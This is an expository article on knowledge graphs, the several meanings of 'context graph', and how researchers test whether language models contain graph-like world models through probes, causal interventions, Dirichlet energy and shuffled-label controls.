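# Knowledge graphs and context graphs as accounts of what language models have learned

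## Knowledge graphs, language models and three meanings of context graph

A knowledge graph is a set of facts written as labelled links between entities such as people, places and events. Search engines, online shops and encyclopedias use knowledge graphs to store facts in a form that a computer can search. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains no such list. It produces text using billions of numbers set during training, yet it answers many of the questions that a knowledge graph can answer. Some researchers therefore describe what a language model has learned as a knowledge graph, or as a world model (roughly, an internal stand-in for how things are arranged in the world) with the structure of a graph. The related phrase "context graph" has at least three meanings, only one of which refers to something researchers look for inside a language model.

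### Triples and paths

The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back to at least 1972, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Scholars still dispute the definition. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, a long tutorial, settle on a broad one: a body of data about the real world in which nodes stand for entities and edges stand for relations between them. The unit is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Five triples make a small graph:

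| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | born in | Warsaw |
| Warsaw | capital of | Poland |
| Marie Curie | married to | Pierre Curie |
| Pierre Curie | born in | Paris |
| Paris | capital of | France |

This graph has six nodes and five edges, one for each triple. Every edge is labeled with its relation and has a direction. For example, "capital of" runs from Warsaw to Poland. A path is a chain of edges in which each edge starts at the node where the previous one ended. Following the path from Marie Curie to Pierre Curie, Paris and then France answers the question "Which country's capital was Marie Curie's husband born in?" Researchers call this a multi-hop question because no single triple answers it. A path can also be written as a sequence of entities and relations. *CoKE* (2019), a method for turning the contents of a knowledge graph into vectors, feeds such sequences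 to a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models also use.

None of the five triples has Poland as its subject, so a computer following the arrows from Poland can't reach anything unless someone adds a rule that reverses "capital of". Hogan and colleagues distinguish simple statements, which fit on an edge, from general ones such as "all capitals are cities", which need a rule or something like it. A missing edge may mean only that nobody has entered the fact. Rules can also give wrong answers. For example, the rule that a person born in a country's capital was born in that country fails for Marie Curie. The edge from Warsaw to Poland is true now, but when she was born in Warsaw in 1867, the city was in the Russian Empire and no independent Poland existed.

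Wikidata is a large curated knowledge graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. In 2025 it held about 16 billion triples. Each item has its own identifier because names are ambiguous. For example, the singer and an album are separate items that are both called "Elvis Presley". Statements about an item pair a property with a value, such as "color" with "white" for milk. Editors can add qualifiers to a statement, such as the year of a population figure, and references that give its source. They can also mark a statement as deprecated if it contains a known error. Wikidata is curated in the sense that people chose the properties and can find, check and change any statement, although bots imported much of the content from other databases.

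### What a language model computes

A language model performs next-token prediction, where tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it computes a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token that might come next. After "Marie Curie was born in", a good model gives "Warsaw" a high probability, but nobody can look up her birthplace in the model as they could in a knowledge graph. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the computation again.

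The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation. Training starts with roughly random weights, runs the model on a vast amount of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. No one enters triples. Training on many sentences about Marie Curie may make "Warsaw" the likely continuation, but the training procedure does not specify how the weights store that fact. They could store it as something like a link between two entities, or as a loose collection of tendencies for certain words to follow others.

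The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer modifies the vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers, and each representation consists of 4,096 numbers. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final representation of the last token.

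Inside each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier token and mixes in their information in those proportions. A word's representation therefore depends on the words before it. "Paris" is represented differently in a sentence about the Trojan War than in one about France, provided the words that show which Paris is meant come first.

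A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. The prompt, the text the model receives, changes only the model's representations, and whatever the model picks up from that text is lost once the text is gone. A correct answer can therefore come from either the weights or the prompt. If the prompt only asks where Marie Curie was born, the model has to rely on its weights to answer "Warsaw". If the prompt says that Ilse Varn, an invented person, was born in Oslo, the model can answer "Oslo" even though no training text mentioned her. If the prompt states Curie's birthplace, we can't tell from the answer "Warsaw" whether the model used its weights or the prompt.

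### The graph behind a prompt

In experiments on the inner workings of language models, the context is the prompt, and a context graph is the graph that generated the prompt's text or that the text describes. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) use a task they call in-context graph tracing. They place ordinary words on the nodes of a graph chosen in advance, such as a square grid, and create the prompt by taking a random walk along the edges and writing down each word on the way. The words "apple" and "sand" can appear next to each other in the prompt only if they are neighbours on the grid. For a ring-shaped graph, the researchers instead list random pairs of neighbours.

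A context graph of this kind carries less information than Wikidata because its edges have no labels and the only relation is adjacency. But it lets researchers isolate the prompt's effect. The meanings the words have from training do not put them on this particular grid, so if the model's representations come to resemble the grid, the resemblance must come from the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports mostly discouraging results on whether models can then use such an arrangement. A prompt can also state a graph in sentences, for example by listing the five facts about the Curies. From here on, "context graph" without further qualification means the graph behind a prompt.

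### Facts with time, place and source

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Context Graph*, use the phrase differently, for a knowledge graph in which each fact has a fourth part recording its circumstances, such as the period in which it holds, the place and the source. An online guide to AI agents, also titled *Context Graph*, summarises the scheme and gives the example of Steve Jobs, who was chairman of Apple twice in very different situations. Plain triples would record both periods as the same fact, but adding dates keeps them separate. Adding dates would also repair the edge from Warsaw to Poland.

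The idea is older than this use of the name. Wikidata's qualifiers and references serve much the same purpose, and Hogan and colleagues already discuss context as the setting in which a piece of knowledge holds true. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) uses a looser variant, in which a triple's context consists of other triples from the same source passage, selected for similarity of meaning.

Xu and colleagues also connect their graph to a language model. Their system retrieves candidate answers with the surrounding information, ranks them, and has the model judge whether it has enough to answer. According to the guide, the system answered 54.7% of the questions in the QALD-10 test set exactly right, compared with 38.1% when the researchers withheld the context. On another test set, WikiWebQuestions, it answered 78.8% exactly right with the context and 67.3% without it. These large differences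 measure how much a model gains from information supplied to it. The graph stays outside the model, so the gain could be just as large if the weights contained nothing like a graph.

### Records of decisions, and the claim that they are world models

The phrase reached a much wider public through business in December 2025, when Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg, partners at the investment firm Foundation Capital, published an essay called "AI's trillion-dollar opportunity: Context graphs". Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* recounts how software vendors hurried to adopt the term, but its analyst objects that many disciplines had long been building pieces of such a graph. In Foundation Capital's *Context graphs, one month in*, Garg describes a context graph as an organisation's memory of how it actually makes decisions. Business software records outcomes, and Gupta and Garg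 want it to record "decision traces" as well, meaning which exception applied, which precedent mattered, and who approved the decision and why.

PlayerZero, which sells tools for dealing with faults in running software and has Foundation Capital as an investor, gives an example in *Context Graphs*. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, proposes a 20% discount for a customer's renewal, although company policy caps discounts at 10%. It supports the proposal with evidence of three serious outages, an open threat to cancel, and a similar exception that a vice president approved in the previous quarter. Finance approves the discount. The customer database records only the 20% discount, while a context graph would also keep the evidence and the approval and link them to it.

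Vendors do not agree on what else belongs in the graph. Neo4j's *Graphs, knowledge graphs, & context graphs* adds a company's existing knowledge graph and the history of conversations. IBM's *What is a context graph?* presents the graph mainly as a way to decide what to put into a prompt, and adds that the model does not typically take in the graph itself. Other software selects part of the graph and turns that part into a line of text. The commercial and experimental senses overlap here, because the selected part is the graph behind a prompt, and one could study how the model represents it, as with Park and colleagues' grid.

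A context graph can be largely independent of the language model used with it. Kumar (2026), in *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents*, formally defines a context graph as G = (V, E, P_V, P_E, T). V is a set of entities such as tasks, people and contracts, and E is a set of directed links between them, such as "depends on" or "owned by". P_V and P_E attach properties to the entities and links, and T is a counter that advances with every change. Kumar's graph tracks the current state of a business more than the reasons behind decisions. Hand-written rules watch for events such as a contract that expires within seven days, and a formula ranks the resulting alerts for each employee. The language model then words the notification, and Kumar states that it does no reasoning about the graph. Replacing it with another model would leave the nodes and edges unchanged.

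PlayerZero's argument for calling a context graph a world model borrows from robotics, where a world model predicts what will happen if a robot takes a certain action in a certain state. On this view, a company also has regularities, such as how exceptions get approved or which changes to a program tend to cause trouble. With enough recorded cases, software could learn these regularities and answer questions about changes that nobody has made yet. PlayerZero says that a context graph that can't be used to answer "what if" questions is only a search index, which is a reasonable test. It describes simulations of this sort in its own product but gives no figures for how often their predictions are correct.

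If they do come true, the world model would consist of the database and whatever software learns from it. PlayerZero itself proposes to "keep the model fixed" and let the record grow. Gupta's case for the product also separates the model from the record. In an interview with the finance software company Ramp (2026), she explains that people may reject a model's output because "they have some context the model doesn't". If she is right, companies need context graphs because language models have not learned what is in them. The success of such a product would therefore not be evidence that a language model has a graph or a world model inside it. If anything, it would suggest that the language model lacks something.

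Even the record is partly interpretation. Critics told Foundation Capital that software can log what people did but cannot observe why they did it. Garg accepts this and expects to infer the reasons from patterns over time. Some of the links marked "why" would then be conjectures by the person or software that builds the graph.

### Learned or supplied structure

The same difficulty arises for a graph of what a language model knows. Suppose a researcher asks a model five questions about the Curies, gets five correct answers and draws a graph with five edges. The answers came from the model, but the researcher chose the entities, named the relations and decided what would count as an edge. The model could have given those answers whether it stores connected facts or five unrelated phrases. When a prompt contains a walk on a grid, the researcher knows the true graph, having made it, but a model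 might continue the walk correctly just by repeating steps it has recently seen. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mix walks on two competing graphs to distinguish such copying from a grasp of the whole layout. In each case, even an accurate graph may leave open the main question of whether it describes structure that the model learned or structure that the researcher or the data supplied.

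## What it means for a model to contain a graph or a world model

Researchers can't separate learned structure from supplied structure without a definition of what a network would have to contain. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function can recover a simplified version of the world from the network's internal state. Other researchers judge world models by a network's outputs, or reserve the term for models that can predict the effects of actions. A graph of facts can meet some of these definitions but not others.

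### Two routes to a simplified world

The definition starts with a world, W, which can be anything the data are about. An observation function, α, turns the world into the network's input, X. For example, a camera turns a living room into images, and writers turn events into text. The network computes an output, Y, from X. Li and colleagues split this computation at some layer into two functions, f₁, which maps X to an internal state, Z, and f₂, which maps Z to Y. In a language model, Z could be the representations at one layer.

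The world model itself, M, is a simplified version of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, M might be the robot's position on a floor plan. One function, φ₁, maps the world to M, and another, g, maps the internal state to M. The network contains the world model if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where ∘ means that the function on the right comes first. In words, two routes from the world to the floor plan must lead to the same result. On one route, a person looks at the room and marks the robot's position. On the other, the camera records the room, the network processes the image as far as the chosen layer, and g reads the position from the numbers there. The equation only has to hold to a good approximation, since few networks do anything perfectly.

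Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Without this restriction, the definition would be empty, because one could choose any g and define M as its output. A very complicated g might also compute M itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Usually g is linear, meaning it computes weighted sums of the numbers in Z. A probe is a simple function that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from representations.

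Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| W | World | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α | Observation | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | Input | Text of a review |
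| Z | Internal state | Values of all the neurons |
| Y | Output | Next character |
| M | World model | The reviewer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | World to M | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | Internal state to M | Reading the value of one neuron |

### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

A network can satisfy the equation simply because its input already contains M. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital. If a network receives such counts as input, finding the same relation inside it is little evidence that the network learned it. For the same reason, Li and colleagues think more work is needed before the linear maps of city locations found in language models can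 be called learned.

The condition also matters for Park and colleagues' experiment, in which the prompt lists the words visited on a walk through a grid that the model is not shown. If the walk is long enough, the pairs of adjacent words in the prompt give all the grid's edges. Whether a model that represents the grid has learned it therefore depends on whether listing those pairs is considered as simple as the probe.

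The output can also make a world model trivial. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must compute sentiment, so finding it inside the network is unsurprising. Finding it in Radford's network is more surprising because that network was trained only to predict characters. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function can read M from the output. This differs from the use of "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

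Even a learned and emergent world model may have no effect on the output. Suppose Z consists of two halves and f₂ reads only one of them. A probe could find a perfect floor plan in the other half, but the robot would move the same way without it. For a world model to be *causal*, its value must predict some aspect of what the network does. If h extracts that aspect from the output and φ₂ predicts it from M, the requirement is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron. The network wrote negative text when they fixed it at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

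A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, so that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. The sentiment neuron is not causally complete, because knowing that a reviewer is pleased is not enough to determine the next character. Li and colleagues suggest that small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, may contain causally complete world models. They do not expect anyone to find one in ChatGPT.

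Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only for part of the world. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) studied two language models, BART and T5, after further training on text from miniature worlds. In one of these worlds, a text adventure called TextWorld, a graph records facts such as which object is in which container. If the chest holds only a key and the player takes the key, the chest becomes empty, although this isn't stated in the text.

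A simple probe read this graph from the models' representations one proposition at a time. For T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9% of entities and pairs of entities. Models with random weights reached at most 74.5%, and a baseline without any language model reached 81.8%. The probe recovered the entire graph in only 53.8% of cases. Changing the representations changed the generated text in predictable ways. But there is no evidence that the same world model helps explain how T5 handles text on other subjects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

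### Judging a world model by its outputs

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, need no access to Z. They assume that the world is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and rules for how each token moves it from one state to another. In a street map, for example, the intersections are states and the turns are tokens. Like a knowledge graph, the map has nodes and labelled, directed edges.

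By their definition, a model recovers the world if, after any valid sequence, it can generate exactly the continuations that the world allows from the state the sequence leads to. In practice, a model "can generate" a continuation if it gives each token in it more than some small probability.

A perfect lookup table meets this definition but not the one based on internal states. Tic-tac-toe has roughly half a million possible move sequences, so a program could store every one with its legal next moves. That program would recover the game in Vafa's sense. Li and colleagues, however, use such a table as an example of a system that predicts perfectly but can't helpfully be described as having a model of the game. They care about how a system produces its answers, partly because this affects whether it will succeed in untested cases.

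Their formal definition excludes the table less easily than their intuition does. Suppose that Z has a separate number for each row of the table, equal to 1 when the program is using that row and 0 otherwise. A linear g could then assign the correct board to every row. This g would itself be a table of half a million boards, so to exclude it the researcher would have to limit the size of g as well as require it to be linear. The definition also means that no network could count as having learned the tic-tac-toe board if the input records the square chosen on each turn, because a linear function can then read the board from the input by adding up each player's moves.

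The disagreement matters less when sequences can be arbitrarily long. A taxi can circle a block any number of times, so no finite table of whole routes can list every valid route. A program that handles every valid route must treat different routes to the same corner alike, but a simple function may still be unable to recover the corner from the program's internal state.

A network can also pass a test of its internal representations but fail a test of its behaviour. Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models' representations appeared to encode the taxi's location, but the street map implied by their outputs bore little resemblance to the real one.

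Outputs that are nearly always right can also be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that has no information about the board and always gives each column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Neither definition specifies what a world model should be useful for. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) compares three models of the solar system. With a map, one can work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets with a crank, also allows predictions, such as the date of the next eclipse. But its gears fix the orbits, so finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places requires the third model, a full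 physical simulation. Andreas concludes that being a model is a matter of degree, which depends on the questions a model can be used to answer and how much work is left for the user.

Andreas places the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. A map can also contradict itself. When researchers changed a model's representations so that Sundar Pichai became the head of Apple, its representation of Google did not change to match. He compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

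A knowledge graph is a map in this sense. You can use it to find the country whose capital is Pierre Curie's birthplace, but it contains no rules for working out what would follow if he had been born elsewhere. Li and colleagues deliberately define a world model to cover the state of the world but not the effects of actions, so a map is enough. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires a world model to cover how actions change the world. By that standard, a language model could encode every triple in Wikidata and still lack a world model. PlayerZero's test of "what if" questions is similarly strict.

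### Four claims about a graph

Li and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to a graph of stored facts, because the facts don't change with the input. For the Curie graph, M could be a list with one entry for every possible triple. Six entities and three relations allow 90 triples that link two different entities, and five of these are in the graph. Marie Curie's birthplace and the rest of the list are the same for every input, so a function that ignored the network and always returned this list would satisfy the equation. It would do equally well on the raw input, so the graph would not count as learned.

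To avoid this, a researcher can vary the entity and check whether one probe recovers the birthplaces of people who were not in the probe's training data. A context graph fits the definition more directly because it changes from prompt to prompt.

With that adjustment, the definitions separate four claims that people may have in mind when they say that a language model contains a graph:

1. A researcher can write the model's answers as a graph.
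2. The answers cohere, meaning that they obey the constraints that a single graph would impose.
3. The model's internal states encode the graph, so that a simple function can recover it.
4. The model uses the graph, so that changing the encoded graph changes what the model outputs, or the model succeeds at a task that requires the graph.

Being able to write a model's answers as a graph is very little evidence that the model contains one. A program that picks a name at random whenever someone asks about a marriage might name Pierre as Marie Curie's husband and then someone else as Pierre's wife. Both answers can be edges in a graph, but they are inconsistent, and the program neither encodes nor uses a graph.

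Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a similar test of coherence. A model that represents the cup as to the right of the dog should also represent the dog as to the left of the cup. They add that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, because many other things cohere, including what most Westerners believe. A coherent graph can also be false, as an outdated map can be.

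Coherent answers also don't imply that a simple function can recover the graph. Suppose an engineer writes a program that stores a table of consistent answers, with each row encrypted under a different key, and decrypts only the row it needs. Its answers cohere perfectly, but no simple function can read the graph from the stored numbers. Conversely, a model might encode a graph accurately and still give incoherent answers because it does not use the graph.

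A system can encode information without using it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines someone who could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. The map would still carry information about the streets, but that information would play no part in what the person did. Yetman treats an internal state as a representation of something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

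A probe's success can reveal little about how well a model performs. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a planning program, which is not a language model, on a simulated control task. Linear probes recovered the state of the task about equally well from all four, scoring 0.89 or 0.90 out of 1, but the planners' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. All four may have used the state to some extent, but the probe scores did not predict which would do best.

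Even evidence that a model uses a graph may concern only part of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects the output, so it is a good candidate for a node that the model uses. The experiment does not show that the model uses any edge, such as the one from the bridge to San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz treat such factual links as a further level of understanding, which builds on concepts such as the bridge.

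### Whether "simple" is too vague

Much depends on what counts as "simple", and nobody has said where the limit lies. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm, swaps those states between runs on different inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the swapping test 100% of the time on a task they could not perform. Without a limit on complexity, even interventions can produce false evidence that a model uses the structure attributed to it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit.

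Requiring the probe to be linear does not remove the problem. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) gave small networks points on a square in disguised form. A linear probe recovered the points almost perfectly from untrained networks once the hidden layer had about 100 units. With enough random features, a linear probe can read out nearly any smooth property.

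Li and colleagues respond by comparing the network with a control instead of looking for an absolute boundary. The researcher replaces f₁ with a random function from X to Z and checks whether an equally simple g can still recover M. If it cannot, f₁ has probably transformed the input in a non-trivial way, whichever class of simple functions the researcher chose. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which instead trained probes on random labels and found that some learned these almost as well as real ones.

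This makes the definition testable, but the test can miss real differences. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, M was readable from both random and trained networks, so the trained networks would fail the control. Yet the two were organised very differently. At a width of 1,024 units, position on the square linearly explained over 99% of the variation in the internal state of networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in random networks. When the control fails, the probe's success is therefore weak evidence, but the network may still have learned the structure.

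It also helps to allow the equation to hold approximately, as long as researchers report how close the match is. The TextWorld probe did far better than its baselines on single entities but got nearly half of the complete graphs wrong. Li and colleagues read such results as evidence for a world model that explains part of a system's behaviour, with cruder rules of thumb perhaps explaining the rest. Whether an approximation is good enough still depends on its purpose, since a graph that is right about 97% of entities may be adequate for describing a room but not for following a long path.

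"Human-interpretable" is harder to defend, and Li and colleagues concede that the term is somewhat vague. A control can test g, but it cannot show whether M has the right label. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that distinguished true from false statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not reliably in the negated ones.

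The relations in a graph can be mislabelled in the same way. Andreas suggests that a model might have one relation linking American companies to their chief executives and another for companies elsewhere. A researcher looking for a single "chief executive of" relation would find a mixture of the two, and might conclude that the model encodes the relation poorly.

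## How a hypothesised graph differs from a measured one

A researcher fixes the nodes and edges of a hypothesised graph before looking at the model. Testing it gives a score for how well the model's answers or representations fit its edges, but can't reveal relations that nobody thought to include, such as Andreas's two kinds of chief executive. A measured graph comes from a stated procedure, such as linking every pair of words whose representations are close enough, so it can contain edges that nobody expected. But the procedure may produce edges even if the model contains nothing like a graph.

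Suppose a model represents four words, A, B, C and D, as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of as long vectors. A researcher can test the hypothesis that the words form the path A-B-C-D by checking whether neighbours on the path lie close together. To measure a graph, the researcher could link every pair of words up to a certain distance apart. For the same four numbers, a limit of 1 gives exactly the path A-B-C-D, a limit of 2 gives five of the six possible edges, a limit of 3 gives all six, and a limit of 0.5 gives none.

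### Choices that shape the result

Even a measured graph depends on assumptions, because someone has to choose the nodes and the procedure.

| Choice | How it can change the graph |
|---|---|
| Nodes | An entity that is not on the list can't appear, and neither can its edges |
| Relation labels | A relation that the model divides differently can look weak or confused |
| Prompt wording | Another phrasing can produce another answer, or another representation of the same word |
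| Layer | Two words can be close together in one layer and far apart in the next |
| Averaging | The mean over many occurrences of a word is less noisy but hides differences between contexts |
| Similarity threshold | A lower threshold adds edges and shortens paths |
| Projection | A flat picture shows two directions and hides the others |

In *ICLR*, Park and colleagues average each word's representations over the latest 50 tokens before plotting them. To compare the representations with an ideal drawing of the graph, they use the last layer for grids but layer 10 for the ring, because the ring is visible there. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, the ring appears in the second and third directions of greatest variation instead of the first and second. These choices are reasonable, but someone who looks through 16 layers and three pairs of directions has 48 plots in which to find a ring.

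*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" spots because they had tested so many. The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. Several of the model's directions of variation correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests removes this kind of error, as does choosing the layer and projection in advance.

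### Dirichlet energy and distance correlation

The most common score for a hypothesised graph is its Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between linked nodes:

E = Σ over edges (i, j) of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the representation of node i, usually averaged over several occurrences of the word, and the double bars denote length. The path A-B-C-D has an energy of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Park and colleagues count each edge in both directions, which doubles every value but does not affect comparisons between them.

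Low energy is meant to show that linked nodes lie close together, but any graph also reaches the lowest possible energy, zero, if all its nodes coincide (the trivial minimum). Shrinking the representations also lowers the energy without changing their arrangement. At 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the four words would have an energy of only 0.03. Park and colleagues argue that their representations have not collapsed, since the words remain distinct in the pictures and the model predicts neighbours well. They also repeat the analysis after centring the representations and dividing them by their standard deviation, and get similar but noisier curves.

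Lepori and colleagues, in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide by the total over all pairs:

E_norm = (Σ over edges of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²) / (Σ over all pairs of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²)

The squared distances between the six pairs add up to 20, so the path scores 3/20 = 0.15. Scaling all the representations up or down doesn't change the score. If all the nodes coincide, the score is 0/0, which is undefined rather than perfect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues instead divide by the spread of the nodes around their mean, with each node weighted by its number of links. The same path then scores 3/5.5, or about 0.55, so values from different papers are often not comparable.

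Energy ignores how far apart the unlinked nodes are from one another, except through the normalisation. Distance correlation, which Lepori and colleagues also use, covers every pair:

DC = corr(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, d(i, j))

The first distance is the straight-line distance between two representations. The second, d(i, j), is the distance in the graph, which on a grid is the number of steps along the edges. For the path A-B-C-D, the correlation is 1 because the number of steps between any two words equals the distance between their numbers. Even a perfect flat grid has a correlation slightly below 1 because diagonals are shorter than the routes along the edges.

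Both scores treat connected nodes as ones that should be close together, and ignore the labels and directions of edges. That suits a grid of words but is a poor test for most knowledge graphs. A model might represent "capital of" as a fixed displacement, so that the step from Paris to France is the same as the step from Warsaw to Poland. The relation would then be easy to recover even if each capital lay far from its country. High energy is therefore evidence that the model does not encode edges as closeness, but the model could still encode the graph in another way.

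### Why the pictures resemble the graph

Park and colleagues draw their pictures with principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average vector and then finds the directions, called principal components, in which the resulting vectors vary most. PCA uses no information about the edges, yet the picture can look like the graph. They prove that the picture must look like the graph if the representations minimise the energy in a certain sense.

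The proof uses an older method for drawing graphs. Each node is assigned a number, and the squares of all the numbers must add up to 1. The assignment with the least energy, z⁽¹⁾, gives every node the same number, which is the trivial minimum again. The second, z⁽²⁾, has the least energy among assignments orthogonal to z⁽¹⁾, meaning those whose numbers add up to zero. The third, z⁽³⁾, has the least energy among those orthogonal to both. The graph's spectral embedding places each node on a plane, with z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as its coordinates. This embedding turns a ring into a circle and a square grid into a slightly distorted square.

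For the four-word path, z⁽²⁾ alone is enough. It places the words at 0, 0.88, 2.12 and 3 when rescaled to run from 0 to 3. The normalised energy is then 0.146, the lowest possible for this path and slightly below the 0.15 for evenly spaced words.

Let H be a matrix with one row for each node's representation. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the rows extend in a set of perpendicular directions. The theorem states that if H has the least energy of all matrices whose first few singular values are at least ε₁ > ε₂ > … > 0, respectively, then its first principal component is z⁽²⁾, its second is z⁽³⁾, and so on. Without these lower limits, the matrix with the least energy would be all zeros.

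The energy of H equals Σ σₖ² E(uₖ), where the uₖ are orthogonal assignments of numbers to nodes. This total is lowest when each σₖ is as small as the limits allow and the largest σₖ is paired with the uₖ of lowest energy, so u₁ = z⁽¹⁾, u₂ = z⁽²⁾ and so on. PCA then subtracts the average, which removes the constant z⁽¹⁾ and leaves z⁽²⁾ as the first component.

The theorem does not show that a language model minimises energy. A picture that resembles the spectral embedding does not imply low energy either, because the directions missing from the picture may add a lot of energy. Park and colleagues compared the first two components with the spectral embedding and found a cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match) between 0.93 and 0.95 for the grid and the ring, but only about 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice.

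In one of Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiments, a 16-word ring became clearly visible in the first two components as the prompt grew longer, but the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076. If the representations as a whole were becoming organised as a ring, the energy should have fallen. Sixteen average vectors can differ in up to 15 independent directions, and a plot of the first two components shows only two of them.

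### Shuffled labels and rival graphs

A score of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong graph would score. If a researcher assigns the four labels to the four positions on the path at random, each of the six pairs is equally likely to become an edge. The path has three edges, so on average they account for half of the total, and the expected score is 0.50.

The path does much better than that, but so does a star that links B to each of the other words. The star has an energy of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and a score of 0.30. If the true graph is the path, the star does much better than chance even though it has one wrong edge and lacks a correct one. The path also has a higher distance correlation, 1 compared with about 0.45 for the star. A researcher who had tested only the star might have reported that the model represents a star.

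Four nodes are too few for strong evidence even in favour of the path. There are 4!/2 = 12 different paths through four words, and only A-B-C-D scores 0.15. A path chosen at random would do as well one time in 12, or about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. Sixteen words, by contrast, fit on a four-by-four grid in about 2.6 trillion distinct ways. Nobody can try them all, so the researcher draws a random sample of B relabellings and estimates

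p = (1 + number of relabellings that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula used to calculate this p-value for comparisons with randomised networks, and lists shuffled labels as one of the alternatives.

Shuffling also reveals false successes that normalisation misses. If A, B and C lie at 0 and D lies at 100, the path A-B-C-D scores 0.33, well below 0.50, only because the outlier D has a single link. Half of the 12 possible paths have D at one end, and they all score 0.33.

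When rival graphs are compared, each one's normalised energy needs to be judged against its own average after shuffling, because that average depends on the number of edges. A four-by-four grid has 24 edges among 120 possible pairs, so its energy averages 0.20 after shuffling. A ring of the same 16 words has 16 edges and averages 0.13. On raw scores, a model that had learned neither graph would therefore appear to fit the ring better.

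### Untrained networks and word statistics

Even the right graph may score well for reasons other than the network's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how much the layers contribute in Pythia-160m, a small language model, using linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached an R² of about 0.45, which means they explained about 45% of the variation. After the vectors passed through layers with random weights, the probes reached about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones by a small but statistically clear margin. Anyone who compared the probes only with guesswork would have attributed the whole result to the layers.

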